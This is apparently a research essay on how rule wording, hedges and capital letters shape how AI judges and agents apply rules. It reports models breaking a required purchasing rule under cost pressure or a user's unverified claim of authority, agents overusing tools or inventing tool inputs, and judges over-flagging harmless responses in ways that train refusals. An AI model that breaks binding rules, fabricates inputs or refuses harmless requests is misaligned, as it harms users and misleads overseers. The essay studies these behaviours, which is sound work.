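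A judge that missed the "never" in the privacy clause would prefer the response that reveals more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a judge misses the negation one time in ten. If it picks the more private response with probability 0.9 when it reads the clause correctly and 0.1 when it doesn't, its average probability for that response is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That average would make the clause look slightly weak and hide the fact that the judge enforced the opposite rule in a tenth of cases.

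Absolute words, like obligation words, can disappear when a rule is rewritten as a comparison between responses. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for turning general rules into principles for a feedback model. In its example, "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data" first becomes "The assistant should not disclose any personal information", and then "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". The rewriting replaces "always", which refers to every case, with "any", which refers to every piece of information and so sets a stricter threshold that both responses may fail.

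The same researchers tested whether positive principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", work better than negative ones, such as "Choose the response that is least aggressive". They had Llama-3-8B, a small model, choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations under 185 principles. The odds that its choice matched people's were 1.27 times as high for positive principles as for negative ones, which is about the difference between matching 55% and 61% of the time.

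Kyrychenko and colleagues labelled principles on different subjects as positive or negative, rather than wording the same principle both ways, so the subject could explain the difference. Agreement with people's preferences also doesn't measure how well a model enforces a principle. A principle against giving financial advice matched people's choices only 51.3% of the time, but those people weren't applying such a ban, so a judge that enforced it perfectly would often disagree with them.

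The pattern seemed to reverse when the researchers trained a model on 58 of Anthropic's principles. A judge preferred the trained model's answer to the baseline model's 63% of the time under a principle against aggressive responses, but only 25% of the time under a positive principle about putting humanity first. The lowest figure, 23%, was for a negative principle about ethical sensitivity, so framing can't be the whole explanation here either.

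He et al. provide a closer comparison because they reworded individual rules to make judgements more consistent. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each response under twelve interpretive strategies. They measured disagreement between the verdicts using entropy, which is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly. The original privacy rule began "Your response must respect everyone's privacy" and then listed other rights. Changing "must respect" to "must not infringe upon" lowered average entropy from 0.345 to 0.096.

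When one of twelve verdicts differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.41. If every disagreement were like this, the change would have reduced the share of conversations with any disagreement from about 83% to 23%. For three of the five rules the researchers revised, the best version they found was a prohibition.

Part of the improvement probably comes from conversations that have nothing to do with privacy. It's debatable whether a soup recipe "respects" privacy, but it clearly doesn't infringe it. The revision can also change what a rule requires. A response can avoid promoting torture by not mentioning it, but that isn't enough if the rule is to "discourage and oppose" torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, the researchers acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches what its drafter intended.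 If "must never reveal" led every judge to refuse the patient her own address, the entropy would be zero and all the labels would be wrong.

A direct test of "never" would compare "must not reveal" with "must never reveal" in requests like the patient's and in requests from strangers. If "never" affects only the clause's scope, it should change the labels on requests like the patient's but not on those from strangers. If judges also give the clause more weight because of the word, some labels on strangers' requests should change too, particularly where a second clause about helpfulness favours giving the information.

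## Hedges, recommendations and permission to depart

A drafter who doesn't want a clause to bind in every case can soften it in several ways. The table applies five of them to a rule about a neighbour's phone number.

| Kind of softening | Example | What the judge has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker verb | "We recommend that the assistant not reveal the number" | How good a reason justifies departing |
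| Frequency hedge | "The assistant usually doesn't reveal the number" | Which cases are the exceptions |
| Effort hedge | "The assistant should try not to reveal the number" | Whether a failed attempt is a breach |
| Drafter's doubt | "I think the assistant shouldn't reveal the number" | Whether to trust the rule |
| Permission to depart | "This isn't mandatory, and the assistant may still reveal the number" | Whether the clause should affect the verdict at all |

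Effort hedges such as "try not to" are hard for a judge to apply, because it reads only the finished response and can't see how hard the assistant tried. Suppose a summary of the burst-pipe emails omits the neighbour's number, but the quoted text underneath still contains it. The judge can't tell whether the assistant tried and failed or didn't try. The drafter perhaps meant only that a slip should count for less than a deliberate disclosure, but "try not to" doesn't convey that. The experiments below cover weaker verbs, permission and words for probability, but none isolates the effect of "try to".

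### A purchasing assistant and a costly rule

Okamoto, Erol and Erol provide the most detailed evidence on softened rules in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026). They had twelve models act as "Penny", a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system. They instructed Penny to seek good value and mentioned tight budgets. A colleague needed printer toner and listed five suppliers. Three had no environmental certificate, charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered within three days. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, took seven or eight days and had weaker reviews. A model counted as complying if it recommended either certified supplier. With no rule in the prompt, the models recommended one in at most 8% of trials.

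The researchers presented the rule in a note from the company's legal department, which they worded in three ways. In the imperative framing, the department wrote that a state regulation "now requires" certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. In the informational framing, it wrote only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases from uncertified suppliers, and that it wanted staff to be aware of this. In the discretionary framing, it added that the regulation wasn't mandatory and that Penny could still use any supplier, though there was a general push towards certified ones.

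In a further test, the researchers replaced "requires" with other verbs. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model complied when the prompt mentioned no fine. Each figure comes from up to 25 trials, because the researchers left out trials in which the model named no supplier.

| Model | "requires" | "should use" | "expects" | "recommends" | "encourages" | Informational | Discretionary |
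|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 64 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 92 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 96 | 52 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 64 | 68 | 93 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 95 | 84 | 50 | 81 | 25 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 57 | 77 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 72 | 78 | 76 | 84 | 72 | 58 |
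| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 78 | 78 | 71 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 96 | 46 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 48 | 32 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 58 | 50 | 36 | 43 | 19 | 7 |

"Mandates" and "must use" gave the same result as "requires" for ten of the twelve models. When the researchers pooled the verbs into groups, Grok complied in 100% of trials with the "must" verbs and the "should" verbs, but in only 4% with "recommends" and "encourages". GPT-OSS complied in 100% of trials with all three groups, but in 0% when the note described the rule as optional.

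With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval around a single figure is about 20 percentage points wide. Grok's fall from 100% to 8% when the verb changes from "expects" to "recommends" is far too large to be chance. DeepSeek's fall from 96% to 78% is a difference of four or five trials and could be chance, although Okamoto and colleagues say that both models collapse.

### A step instead of a slope

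Averaged over the twelve models, compliance was 98% with "requires", 93% with both "should use" and "expects", 67% with "recommends" and 59% with "encourages". Most of the decline came between "expects" and "recommends", and was mostly due to four models (Grok, Gemini, Gemma and Kimi). A drafter who used these five verbs to express five levels of firmness would get about two levels of compliance from Gemini and one from GPT-OSS.

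A sudden change in what a model chooses doesn't have to come from a sudden change in how it interprets the words. Let w be the force that a model gives the rule and c the cost of following it, measured on the same scale, and suppose that

p(complies) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (w − c)))

with b set at 40. In this invented example, w falls in equal steps from 1.0 for "requires" to 0.9 for "should use", 0.8 for "expects", 0.7 for "recommends" and 0.6 for "encourages". If c is 0.75, the model complies 88% of the time with "expects" and 12% of the time with "recommends". The scale of meaning is perfectly even, but the choice flips where the force of the rule drops below its cost. If c falls to 0.6, compliance with "recommends" rises to 98%, and the step moves down to "encourages".

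Grok complied with softer wording more often when the researchers mentioned fines. With a $7,200 fine and an audit that was "likely" to catch a violation, it complied in 100% of trials with "recommends" and 92% with "encourages". Its low compliance without a fine therefore can't mean that it always treats a recommendation as irrelevant.

Mentioning a small fine made Gemini break a rule more often even when the rule's verb stayed the same, which the formula doesn't predict. When the note mentioned a $2,400 fine and an audit that was "unlikely but possible" to catch a violation, Gemini's compliance fell from 100% to 34% with "requires" and from 96% to 12% with "expects". Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. The word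 for the penalty also mattered. With a $4,800 penalty under the informational framing, Gemini complied in 64% of trials when the note called it a "fine" and 28% when it called it a "charge".

The models rarely overlooked the rule. A judge model classified 6,743 responses that recommended an uncertified supplier, and 96% of them mentioned the regulation or its enforcement, often to explain why the savings mattered more.

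### Was it wrong to ignore an optional rule?

The study counts every recommendation of an uncertified supplier as non-compliance, even when the note told Penny that it could use any supplier. Penny also had instructions to watch costs, and the certified suppliers were more expensive, slower and less well reviewed. A sensible employee given that note would probably buy the cheaper toner. On this view, GPT-OSS understood the note correctly when its compliance fell to 0%, and the models that kept choosing suppliers that charged nearly double misread it.

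The same objection applies to much of the verb test. A state that "encourages" certified suppliers hasn't forbidden the others, so GPT-OSS may have been too strict in choosing a certified one every time. The objection also weakens the results for the informational note, because the note never explained what the regulation required.

GPT-OSS and Grok applied the word "recommends" differently (100% versus 8%). Whichever reading a drafter intended, one of these models would apply her rule wrongly.

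Grok also complied more often when the note only mentioned a regulation (60%) than when the regulation "recommends" certified suppliers (8%). Kimi showed a smaller gap in the same direction. If "recommends" were just a weak push towards compliance, it should have produced at least as much compliance as a bare mention. It seems more likely that these models assume a regulation is binding unless a word such as "recommends" indicates otherwise.

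The objection doesn't apply when the rule "requires" certified suppliers, because a small fine doesn't excuse Gemini for breaking it. It also doesn't apply to the discretionary framing with the largest fine. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, while even a 50% chance of a $7,200 fine would cost $3,600 on average, and the note described the audit risk as "likely". Buying uncertified toner was therefore a poor choice on cost alone, yet Gemini complied in only 18% of these trials and GLM in 27%. Slower delivery might justify some of those choices, but the colleague hadn't mentioned a deadline.

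The invitation to "still use any vendor" may have mattered more in the discretionary note than the phrase "not mandatory". In another condition, Penny's instructions said that competitors had begun to require certified suppliers, and that this was "not mandatory for us" but was becoming standard practice. Average compliance with no fine was 80%, against 15% under the discretionary framing. Only the discretionary note included the invitation, so the invitation may explain much of the gap. The comparison is loose, however, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the report on competitors replaced the regulation or appeared alongside it.

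### Permission from other people

Permission to depart from a rule can come from someone other than the person who wrote it. Okamoto and colleagues added a note in which the purchasing director authorised Penny to use whichever supplier made most sense. Under the informational framing with no fine, this note cut Qwen's compliance from 100% to 0% and GPT-OSS's from 96% to 38%. In another test, the colleague who wanted the toner claimed to be a department head and approved an exception. With no fine mentioned, no model complied with the rule in more than 24% of trials. With the small fine, GPT-OSS still complied in 69% and MiniMax in 50%.

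Even without an appeal to authority, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when the colleague needed the toner urgently and the note mentioned the small fine. The researchers then told Penny that it must follow all applicable laws whatever the user requested. This restored Qwen's compliance to 100%, but left DeepSeek, MiniMax and Gemma at 0%.

The conversations a feedback model judges can contain similar claims. The user with the burst pipe might write "she said I could have her number" or "water is coming through the ceiling". If the privacy clause is hedged only with "generally", the model has to decide whether either sentence justifies Response A, which gives the number. A drafter who wants to make an exception for emergencies but not for unverified claims of consent can state both decisions in the clause.

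### What people understand by "recommends"

People also disagree about the force of "recommends", and some professions have defined it. *World Allergy Organization Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow’s Milk Allergy* follows a medical convention called GRADE. It uses "recommends" for a strong recommendation, which most fully informed patients would want to follow, and "suggests" for a conditional one, which many would not. In Bradner's definitions for internet standards, RECOMMENDED means the same as SHOULD, so an engineer may depart from a RECOMMENDED practice for a good reason.

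Even without a formal definition, doctors may treat a recommendation as close to an order. The *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society* complain that practitioners now feel bound by recommendations however weak the evidence, and that guidelines have come to settle legal disputes over treatment as a result. A doctor used to this who helped draft a constitution might write "we recommend" and expect the feedback model to obey, as GPT-OSS did.

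Human readers also vary in how they respond to weak recommendations. In *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, strong recommendations had a fairly consistent effect on how often respondents intended to use a treatment, but their intentions after weak recommendations varied widely. *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation*, a review of British guidelines on antibiotics for cattle and sheep, quotes a sentence advising that preventive antibiotics "ideally" should not be used and "certainly" should not be used routinely. One vet could read this as a near-ban, and another as permission for occasional use.

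A developer therefore can't call a judge's reading of "recommends" wrong without knowing which convention the drafter intended. Disagreement between human readers is also a poor reason to accept whatever a single judge does, since the judge may apply one reading to every case.

### "Usually", "possible" and "I think"

Psychologists have long asked people to put numbers on words for frequency and probability. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined such studies into a table of 115 expressions, averaging 336 human ratings each. "Usually" has a value of 0.77. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) includes a separate list of human readings, with "we believe" at 75%, "probably" at 70% and "we doubt" at 20%.

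"Usually" and "we believe" express almost the same probability, but they should affect a clause differently. Suppose an assistant gets 100 requests for someone's phone number. If the clause is "the assistant usually doesn't reveal numbers", and "usually" means 77%, declining is right in about 77 cases and giving the number is right in the other 23. If the clause is "we believe the assistant shouldn't reveal numbers", and the drafters are 75% sure, the 25% doubt is about the whole rule and doesn't imply any exceptions. Either declining is right in all 100 cases or the rule itself is a mistake.

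Across 100 cases, a judge that can recognise the exceptions should respond to "usually" with 77 firm labels for declining and 23 for giving the number. A judge that takes account of the drafter's doubt might give every case the same soft label, such as 0.75 for declining. Converting these to hard labels removes the doubt, because all 100 become labels for declining. The same happens with "usually" if the judge can't tell which cases are exceptions and gives each one 0.77.

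Models read many of these words roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. Apart from "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", models generally gave the expressions higher numbers than people did, including negative ones such as "unlikely".

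That could matter for a clause that allows a disclosure when harm is "unlikely". A judge that applies "unlikely" to higher probabilities than the drafter intended would permit slightly riskier disclosures. The effect may be small, and Petridis and colleagues tested the words on their own, not in rules. They also didn't include "usually" or "rarely", so their results can't show whether models treat a "usually" clause as having more exceptions than people do.

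Some models don't interpret probability words consistently. In another test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a fresh prompt what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number, Claude Haiku 4.5's was 15.0 points away and Llama 3 8B's was 27.7 points away, which is worse than the average error of about 25 from answering 50 every time. A small judge like Llama 3 8B could treat the same hedge quite differently from one prompt to the next.

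Duan and colleagues studied how GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use uncertainty words in their own answers. They asked the models to express their uncertainty in words, then used the probabilities people assign to those words to predict which answers were correct. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but were worse than chance for GPT-4o on one set of mathematics problems. This is a reason not to ask a judge for a verdict such as "probably compliant" and then convert "probably" to 0.70 using a human scale. The researchers got better results by basing each word's value on how often the model was right when it used that word.

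Older models had trouble with words in the middle of the frequency scale. In *oLMpics* (2019), models had to complete statements like "rhinoceros [blank] have fur" with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". "Often" or "rarely" was correct in 19% of the training examples, but the models chose them less than 1% of the time. Those models are now obsolete, and the task tested their knowledge of animals as well as their understanding of adverbs.

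Newer models can still treat words with similar but distinct meanings as the same. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, varying how much more with ten words such as "slightly", "somewhat" and "drastically", and recorded the share of time the model set. The ten words produced only five typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, while "moderately" led to 45%. When the prompt gave the current share as 75%, all ten words led to 80%.

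Tabach tested one model and hasn't yet compared its answers with those of people, who might also struggle to separate "slightly" from "marginally". But much as in the purchasing results, a finely graded vocabulary produced only a few distinct outcomes, and the situation often mattered more than the word. Drafters who argue over whether a clause should say "somewhat" or "mildly" may be debating a distinction that the judge won't apply.

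### Leniency in a judge's instructions

The purchasing results come from models acting under pressure to save money, and they don't show how the same models would grade someone else's purchase. Given a single clause and two responses, a judge could choose the certified supplier under "recommends" because nothing in its instructions favours the cheaper one. A step like Grok's is more likely to appear when a second clause, such as one about good value, favours the cheaper supplier. A researcher could test this by showing a judge pairs of Penny's answers under "expects" and "recommends", with and without that second clause.

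Weng and colleagues' judges changed few verdicts when "should avoid" replaced "must not". This is consistent with the results at the upper end of the purchasing scale, where "should use" worked almost as well as "requires" for most models. Weng and colleagues didn't test wording as weak as "recommends" or an explicit statement that the rule was optional.

To give a verdict, a judge has to settle on one interpretation of a vague criterion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses criteria that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, with terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently. As with "generally" in the privacy clause, the drafter may have left the meaning open on purpose, but the judge's labels will still reflect one interpretation.

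Developers can control leniency more directly by telling the judge how much evidence it needs. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes two such instructions for judges that check responses against a list of requirements. The conservative one counts a requirement as met only if that is "directly observable in the response", and treats ambiguous support as a failure. The permissive one also counts a requirement as met if the response as a whole "reasonably and coherently" supports it.

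Suppose a response must not identify the neighbour, but it describes her as the woman upstairs who works nights. That description may or may not identify her. Under the conservative instruction, the judge should mark the requirement as not met, while under the permissive one it may accept the response. Neither instruction changes the requirement, so a drafter can adjust how the judge handles doubtful cases without adding "generally" to the clause, which would suggest exceptions the drafter never intended.

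## Capital letters, urgency and reports of overreaction

"The assistant must never reveal" and "the assistant must NEVER reveal" differ only in emphasis. None of the judging experiments described so far tested capitals on their own. Most of the evidence about emphasis comes from advice for prompt writers, and that advice has largely reversed since 2024.

### From "all caps work" to "Use this tool when"

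Early advice favoured forceful wording. Amatriain (2024), in *Prompt Design and Engineering*, a survey of prompting techniques, said that models don't always react well to friendly language and that "all caps and exclamation marks work!" The only support was one example from ChatGPT, so the survey documents what practitioners believed at the time but doesn't test it.

OpenAI took a different view of GPT-4.1, its April 2025 model. The *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* says that OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which guessed more freely at what users meant. If GPT-4.1 misbehaved, according to OpenAI, one firm, unambiguous sentence would almost always correct it. Capitals, like offers of bribes or tips, were "generally not necessary", and those left over from older prompts could cause GPT-4.1 to pay attention to an instruction "too strictly".

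*Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide for Claude, has a more specific warning about tools, which are functions a model can call while it works, such as web search. Developers had written instructions like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." when their models called a tool too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than earlier models did, and the guide warns that they "might now overtrigger" with such wording. It recommends the plainer "Use this tool when...".

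The old and new advice could each have been right for the models of its time. Suppose a model calls a tool whenever the apparent need for it exceeds a threshold t, and emphasis lowers that threshold by an amount e:

t = t₀ − e

Here t₀ is the threshold under plain wording. In this invented example, the ideal threshold is 1.5. An older model with a t₀ of 2.5 calls the tool too rarely, and emphasis that lowers the threshold by 1.0 corrects this. A newer model with a t₀ of 1.5 needs no correction. The same emphasis lowers its threshold to 0.5, so it calls the tool too often.

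Newer models might also react more strongly to emphasis, which would mean a larger e. Anthropic's phrase "more responsive to the system prompt" suggests a larger e, while its remark that tools older models neglected are "likely to trigger appropriately now" suggests a lower t₀. Telling these two explanations apart would require running the plain and emphatic wordings on both an old and a new model, and Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison.

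### Overreaction without capitals

Some of the instructions that developers report as causing overreaction aren't emphatic. Anthropic says that "If in doubt, use [tool]" makes Opus 4.6 call the tool too often, but the sentence has no words in capitals, no urgency marker and no obligation word. A model that calls the tool in every doubtful case is following the instruction correctly. Instructions to verify work, carried over from prompts for older models, can also make Claude Opus 5 check its work too much. Anthropic recommends deleting these instructions rather than rewording them.

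OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives an example from Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor. Cursor had instructed the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and to get "the FULL picture" before replying. This had helped older models, but on small tasks it often made GPT-5 search repeatedly when it already had enough information. After Cursor softened the wording, changing both its emphasis and its content, GPT-5 made better decisions about when to search.

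Cursor also changed more than the capitals. The old prompt invited extra tool calls without limiting when to make them. With the new prompt, the model was supposed to gather more information if it had made an edit that might only partly meet the request and wasn't confident about it. Cursor didn't report the effect of changing only "THOROUGH" to "thorough", so the capitals may not have contributed to the problem.

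With GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended its advice from capitals to absolute words. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping "always", "never", "must" and "only" for "true invariants", such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, it recommends rules that state the conditions for a decision. The guide's sample rule for searching allows another search if a required date is missing or the user asked for a comprehensive list. OpenAI's *Model guidance* repeats this advice and adds that GPT-5.5 interprets prompts in a "literal and thorough manner".

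By that standard, the privacy clause shouldn't say "never", because it has exceptions, such as the patient who asks about her own records. A drafter could easily keep the word by calling privacy a safety rule, but that wouldn't show that the clause has no exceptions.

### Strong rules that conflict

Absolute rules also cause trouble when two of them conflict in the same case. OpenAI reports that contradictory instructions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it uses up reasoning trying to reconcile them, while another model might pick one at random. In OpenAI's example, an assistant that schedules medical appointments must "always" look up a patient's profile before doing anything else, but in an emergency it must immediately tell the patient to call 911. OpenAI resolves the conflict by adding to the emergency rule an instruction to skip the lookup, rather than by making either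 rule sound more important.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have a similar problem. According to a summary of OpenAI's advice by KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessor but is also more sensitive to a project's rule files. If one rule requires the model to ask when data is missing and another forbids stopping to ask questions, Astra has to guess which takes priority, and in severe cases it may stop work altogether. OpenAI recommends stating the priority explicitly.

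A judge that receives a whole constitution in one prompt could face the same conflict between an absolute privacy clause and an absolute helpfulness clause, and their order might affect its decision. OpenAI says that when instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one closer to the end of the prompt. If a judge did the same, moving the helpfulness clause below the privacy clause could change a preference label even though the wording stayed the same.

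Anthropic found conflicts like these in Claude Code, its coding agent. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes single requests that contained both "DO NOT add comments" and "leave documentation as appropriate". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. Anthropic responded by deleting rules, and removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

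One of the deleted rules barred Claude from writing long comment blocks and limited comments to one short line. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the post, says Anthropic always knew the strict rule would be wrong for some requests, but accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it. Anthropic also deleted repeated instructions, a form of emphasis that earlier Claude models had sometimes needed.

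An outside check supports the claim that the prompt is much shorter, though word counts can't show whether performance held up. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a Product Compass newsletter article, describes capturing the prompts that Claude Code sends to different models. For Opus 4.8, the prompt fell from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (a 69% cut) and 514 with it off (an 81% cut).

Newer models don't respond more strongly to every instruction. Anthropic found that, at medium effort settings or above, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

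### How much the guides can show

The guides are first-hand evidence. Developers know what they trained a model to do, and they can read many transcripts from their own staff's use of it. They also have little reason to invent a problem with their newest products. But they rarely publish the comparisons behind their advice, and the few figures they give don't isolate the effect of emphasis.

OpenAI reports that three reminders raised GPT-4.1's score on a test of software repairs by "close to 20%". One reminder is to keep going until the problem is solved, and it contains no capitals. Another includes "do NOT guess", and the third includes "You MUST plan extensively" and "DO NOT". The gain could come entirely from the content of the reminders rather than the capitals. Still, it shows that a prompt with capitals can work well on GPT-4.1, even though OpenAI says the model may take capitals too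 strictly.

Anthropic's finding of "no measurable loss" also has more than one explanation. It shows that the deleted text as a whole wasn't needed for the coding tests. If the strict rules had been causing overreactions, deleting them might have improved the scores, but Anthropic didn't report an improvement. The tests may not have measured problems such as unwanted comments, which some of the rules were meant to prevent.

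Both companies also use emphatic wording in the sample prompts they publish alongside this advice.

| Guide | Advice | Wording in its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Start without capitals | "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem" |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Keep absolute words for true invariants | "You must always start with an intermediary update" |
| Anthropic, current Claude models | Soften aggressive language for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points" |

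Some of these samples may be out of date. Emphasis can also make sense when a model has a strong habit the developer wants to override. Anthropic's sample, for example, is meant to stop Claude from breaking its prose into bullet points. Anthropic adds that Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so the same instructions "can suppress structure the content needs". This fits the threshold model, in which the same emphasis can correct one model and overcorrect another.

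In another example, Anthropic rates "NEVER use ellipses" as less effective than a version that puts "never" in lower case and explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. This changes both the capitals and the explanation, so the added reason may account for the whole improvement.

Anthropic tells readers to treat advice about a named model as measured on that model, and to retest it before applying it to another. Its warning about overtriggering names only Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. A developer who removes all emphasis from a judge's prompt because of that warning is applying it to a different model and a different task.

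### From unnecessary tool calls to false breaches

The guides are mainly about agents and assistants, and none of them reports a test of emphasis on a judge. Anthropic's July post comes closest when it suggests giving rubrics to "verifier agents", which are effectively judges, but it doesn't discuss how to word the rubrics. Extending the advice to judges therefore relies on an analogy with agents and assistants.

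If emphasis lowers the threshold at which a model uses its search tool, it might also lower the threshold at which a judge finds a breach, since both are deciding whether a condition is met. The judge would then over-flag, finding breaches where the drafter would find none. Under "must NEVER reveal a private individual's personal information", it might penalise a response for giving a plumber's business number or Sherlock Holmes's address, although the clause covers neither.

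To see how much harm this could do, suppose a judge gives every response a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed around 0 for harmless responses and around 2 for breaches, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The table applies the three thresholds from the earlier example to 1,000 responses, 50 of which are breaches.

| Threshold | Breaches caught (of 50) | Harmless responses flagged (of 950) |
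|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 15 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 293 |

When emphasis lowers a judge's threshold from 2.5 to 1.5, the judge catches 20 more breaches and raises 57 more false flags. If the judge starts at 1.5, the same emphasis leads it to catch only 12 more breaches and raise 230 more false flags. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed breach is. But a developer who tested the emphatic clause only on clear breaches would see an improvement in both cases, because false flags appear only among harmless responses.

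The best evidence for the analogy comes from Weng and colleagues, whose judges became somewhat stricter when official-looking additions were made to a policy. Like capitals, these additions made the policy look more serious without changing what it prohibited. But most of the same judges barely reacted to a weaker obligation word, which suggests they weren't very sensitive to forceful wording in general.

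The analogy's main weakness is that the emphasis in a clause may address someone other than the judge. "You MUST use this tool" is an order to the model that reads it. A judge that reads "The assistant must NEVER reveal" can recognise that the order is forceful without becoming quicker to find a breach, because the order is addressed to the assistant. Emphasis addressed to the judge is a closer match, such as "You MUST follow the rules above" in the prompt that Findeis and colleagues used, or the capitalised "Do NOT choose" in some of Anthropic's 2022 clauses.

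Agents also have more opportunity than judges to neglect an instruction. An agent may overlook a tool during a long task, and emphasis can make up for that. A judge is prompted directly about the clause, so there is less neglect for emphasis to correct. A strong tendency to call tools could also come from training on tools, which OpenAI says it increased for GPT-4.1. That training might not affect how the same model interprets a privacy clause.

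Like any other change in strictness, over-flagging affects a preference label only if it counts against one response more than the other. For example, if Response A gave the plumber's business number and Response B refused, over-flagging would favour B. Many labels like this would teach the assistant to refuse harmless requests.

OpenAI describes another failure that could carry over more directly to judges. A model told "you must call a tool before responding to the user" may make up inputs for the tool if it lacks the necessary information. OpenAI recommends telling the model to ask the user for the missing information. Likewise, a judge told that it must quote the sentence that breaks a clause might quote a compliant one when there is no breach. If it is allowed to answer "none", it can follow the instruction without reporting a false breach.

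### What capital letters do inside a model

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) studied capitals separately from wording by changing only the letter case of their test questions. They measured the accuracy of the answers and the attention weights, which are numbers that describe how much each part of a text contributes as a language model processes it.

The researchers tested 13 openly available models, nine that process only text and four that also process images. Two of the nine text models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The text questions came from two multiple-choice tests and one reading test. In the main condition, they put the correct answer in capitals and everything else in lower case.

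Capitals drew extra attention in all seven non-reasoning text models and raised accuracy by an average of up to 8.95 percentage points. On one of the multiple-choice tests, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 29.6% to 44.4%. Writing the answer in alternating case, lIkE tHiS, drew even more attention than capitals did in Qwen2.5-7B, the model the researchers studied most closely, but accuracy usually fell. They suggest that alternating case makes the words harder for the model to process.

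The gain in accuracy doesn't show that "NEVER" would make a model follow a rule better. Dillitzer and colleagues used the answer key to decide which words to capitalise, so the capitals hinted at the answer. They did this to isolate the effect of letter case from mistakes about which words to emphasise. Capitals in a clause can't hint at the verdict in this way, because the clause is the same whichever response is better.

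The multiple-choice tests are closer to a judge's task when the capitals are in the responses than when they are in the clause. A judge also chooses between labelled options, and a response such as "I will NOT share her number" contains capitals. If those capitals attract the judge, the response could win more often than it should. When the researchers reversed the pattern, putting the correct answer in lower case and everything else in capitals or alternating case, accuracy generally fell. This is consistent with models being drawn towards the wrong options, although the questions were also harder to read.

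Contrast mattered as much as the capitals. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 short sentences, each with one word they had chosen in advance, and asked which word had received its primary focus. It named the chosen word 12.6% of the time in normal text, 93.0% when only that word was in capitals, and 10.8% when the whole sentence was in capitals. The researchers acknowledge that a model's report about its own processing may be inaccurate. If the pattern holds in longer prompts, capitalising "NEVER" in every clause of a constitution would not make any one clause stand out.

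In the two reasoning models, capitals raised the share of attention on the answer by only 0.16 percentage points (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) and 0.05 points (gpt-oss-20B), compared with about 2 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy rarely changed by more than half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning reduces the effect of capitals because the model works with the meaning of the text and discards details such as letter case.

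That explanation doesn't fit the attention results. The researchers measured attention while the models processed the prompt, before any reasoning had started. Differences in training are a more likely cause. Reasoning could still explain why accuracy was stable, but the researchers didn't run the same model with reasoning on and off. Also, in the models that process images, unusual letter case shifted attention from the image to the text, and it did so more in the two reasoning models than in the other two.

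### Two kinds of sensitivity

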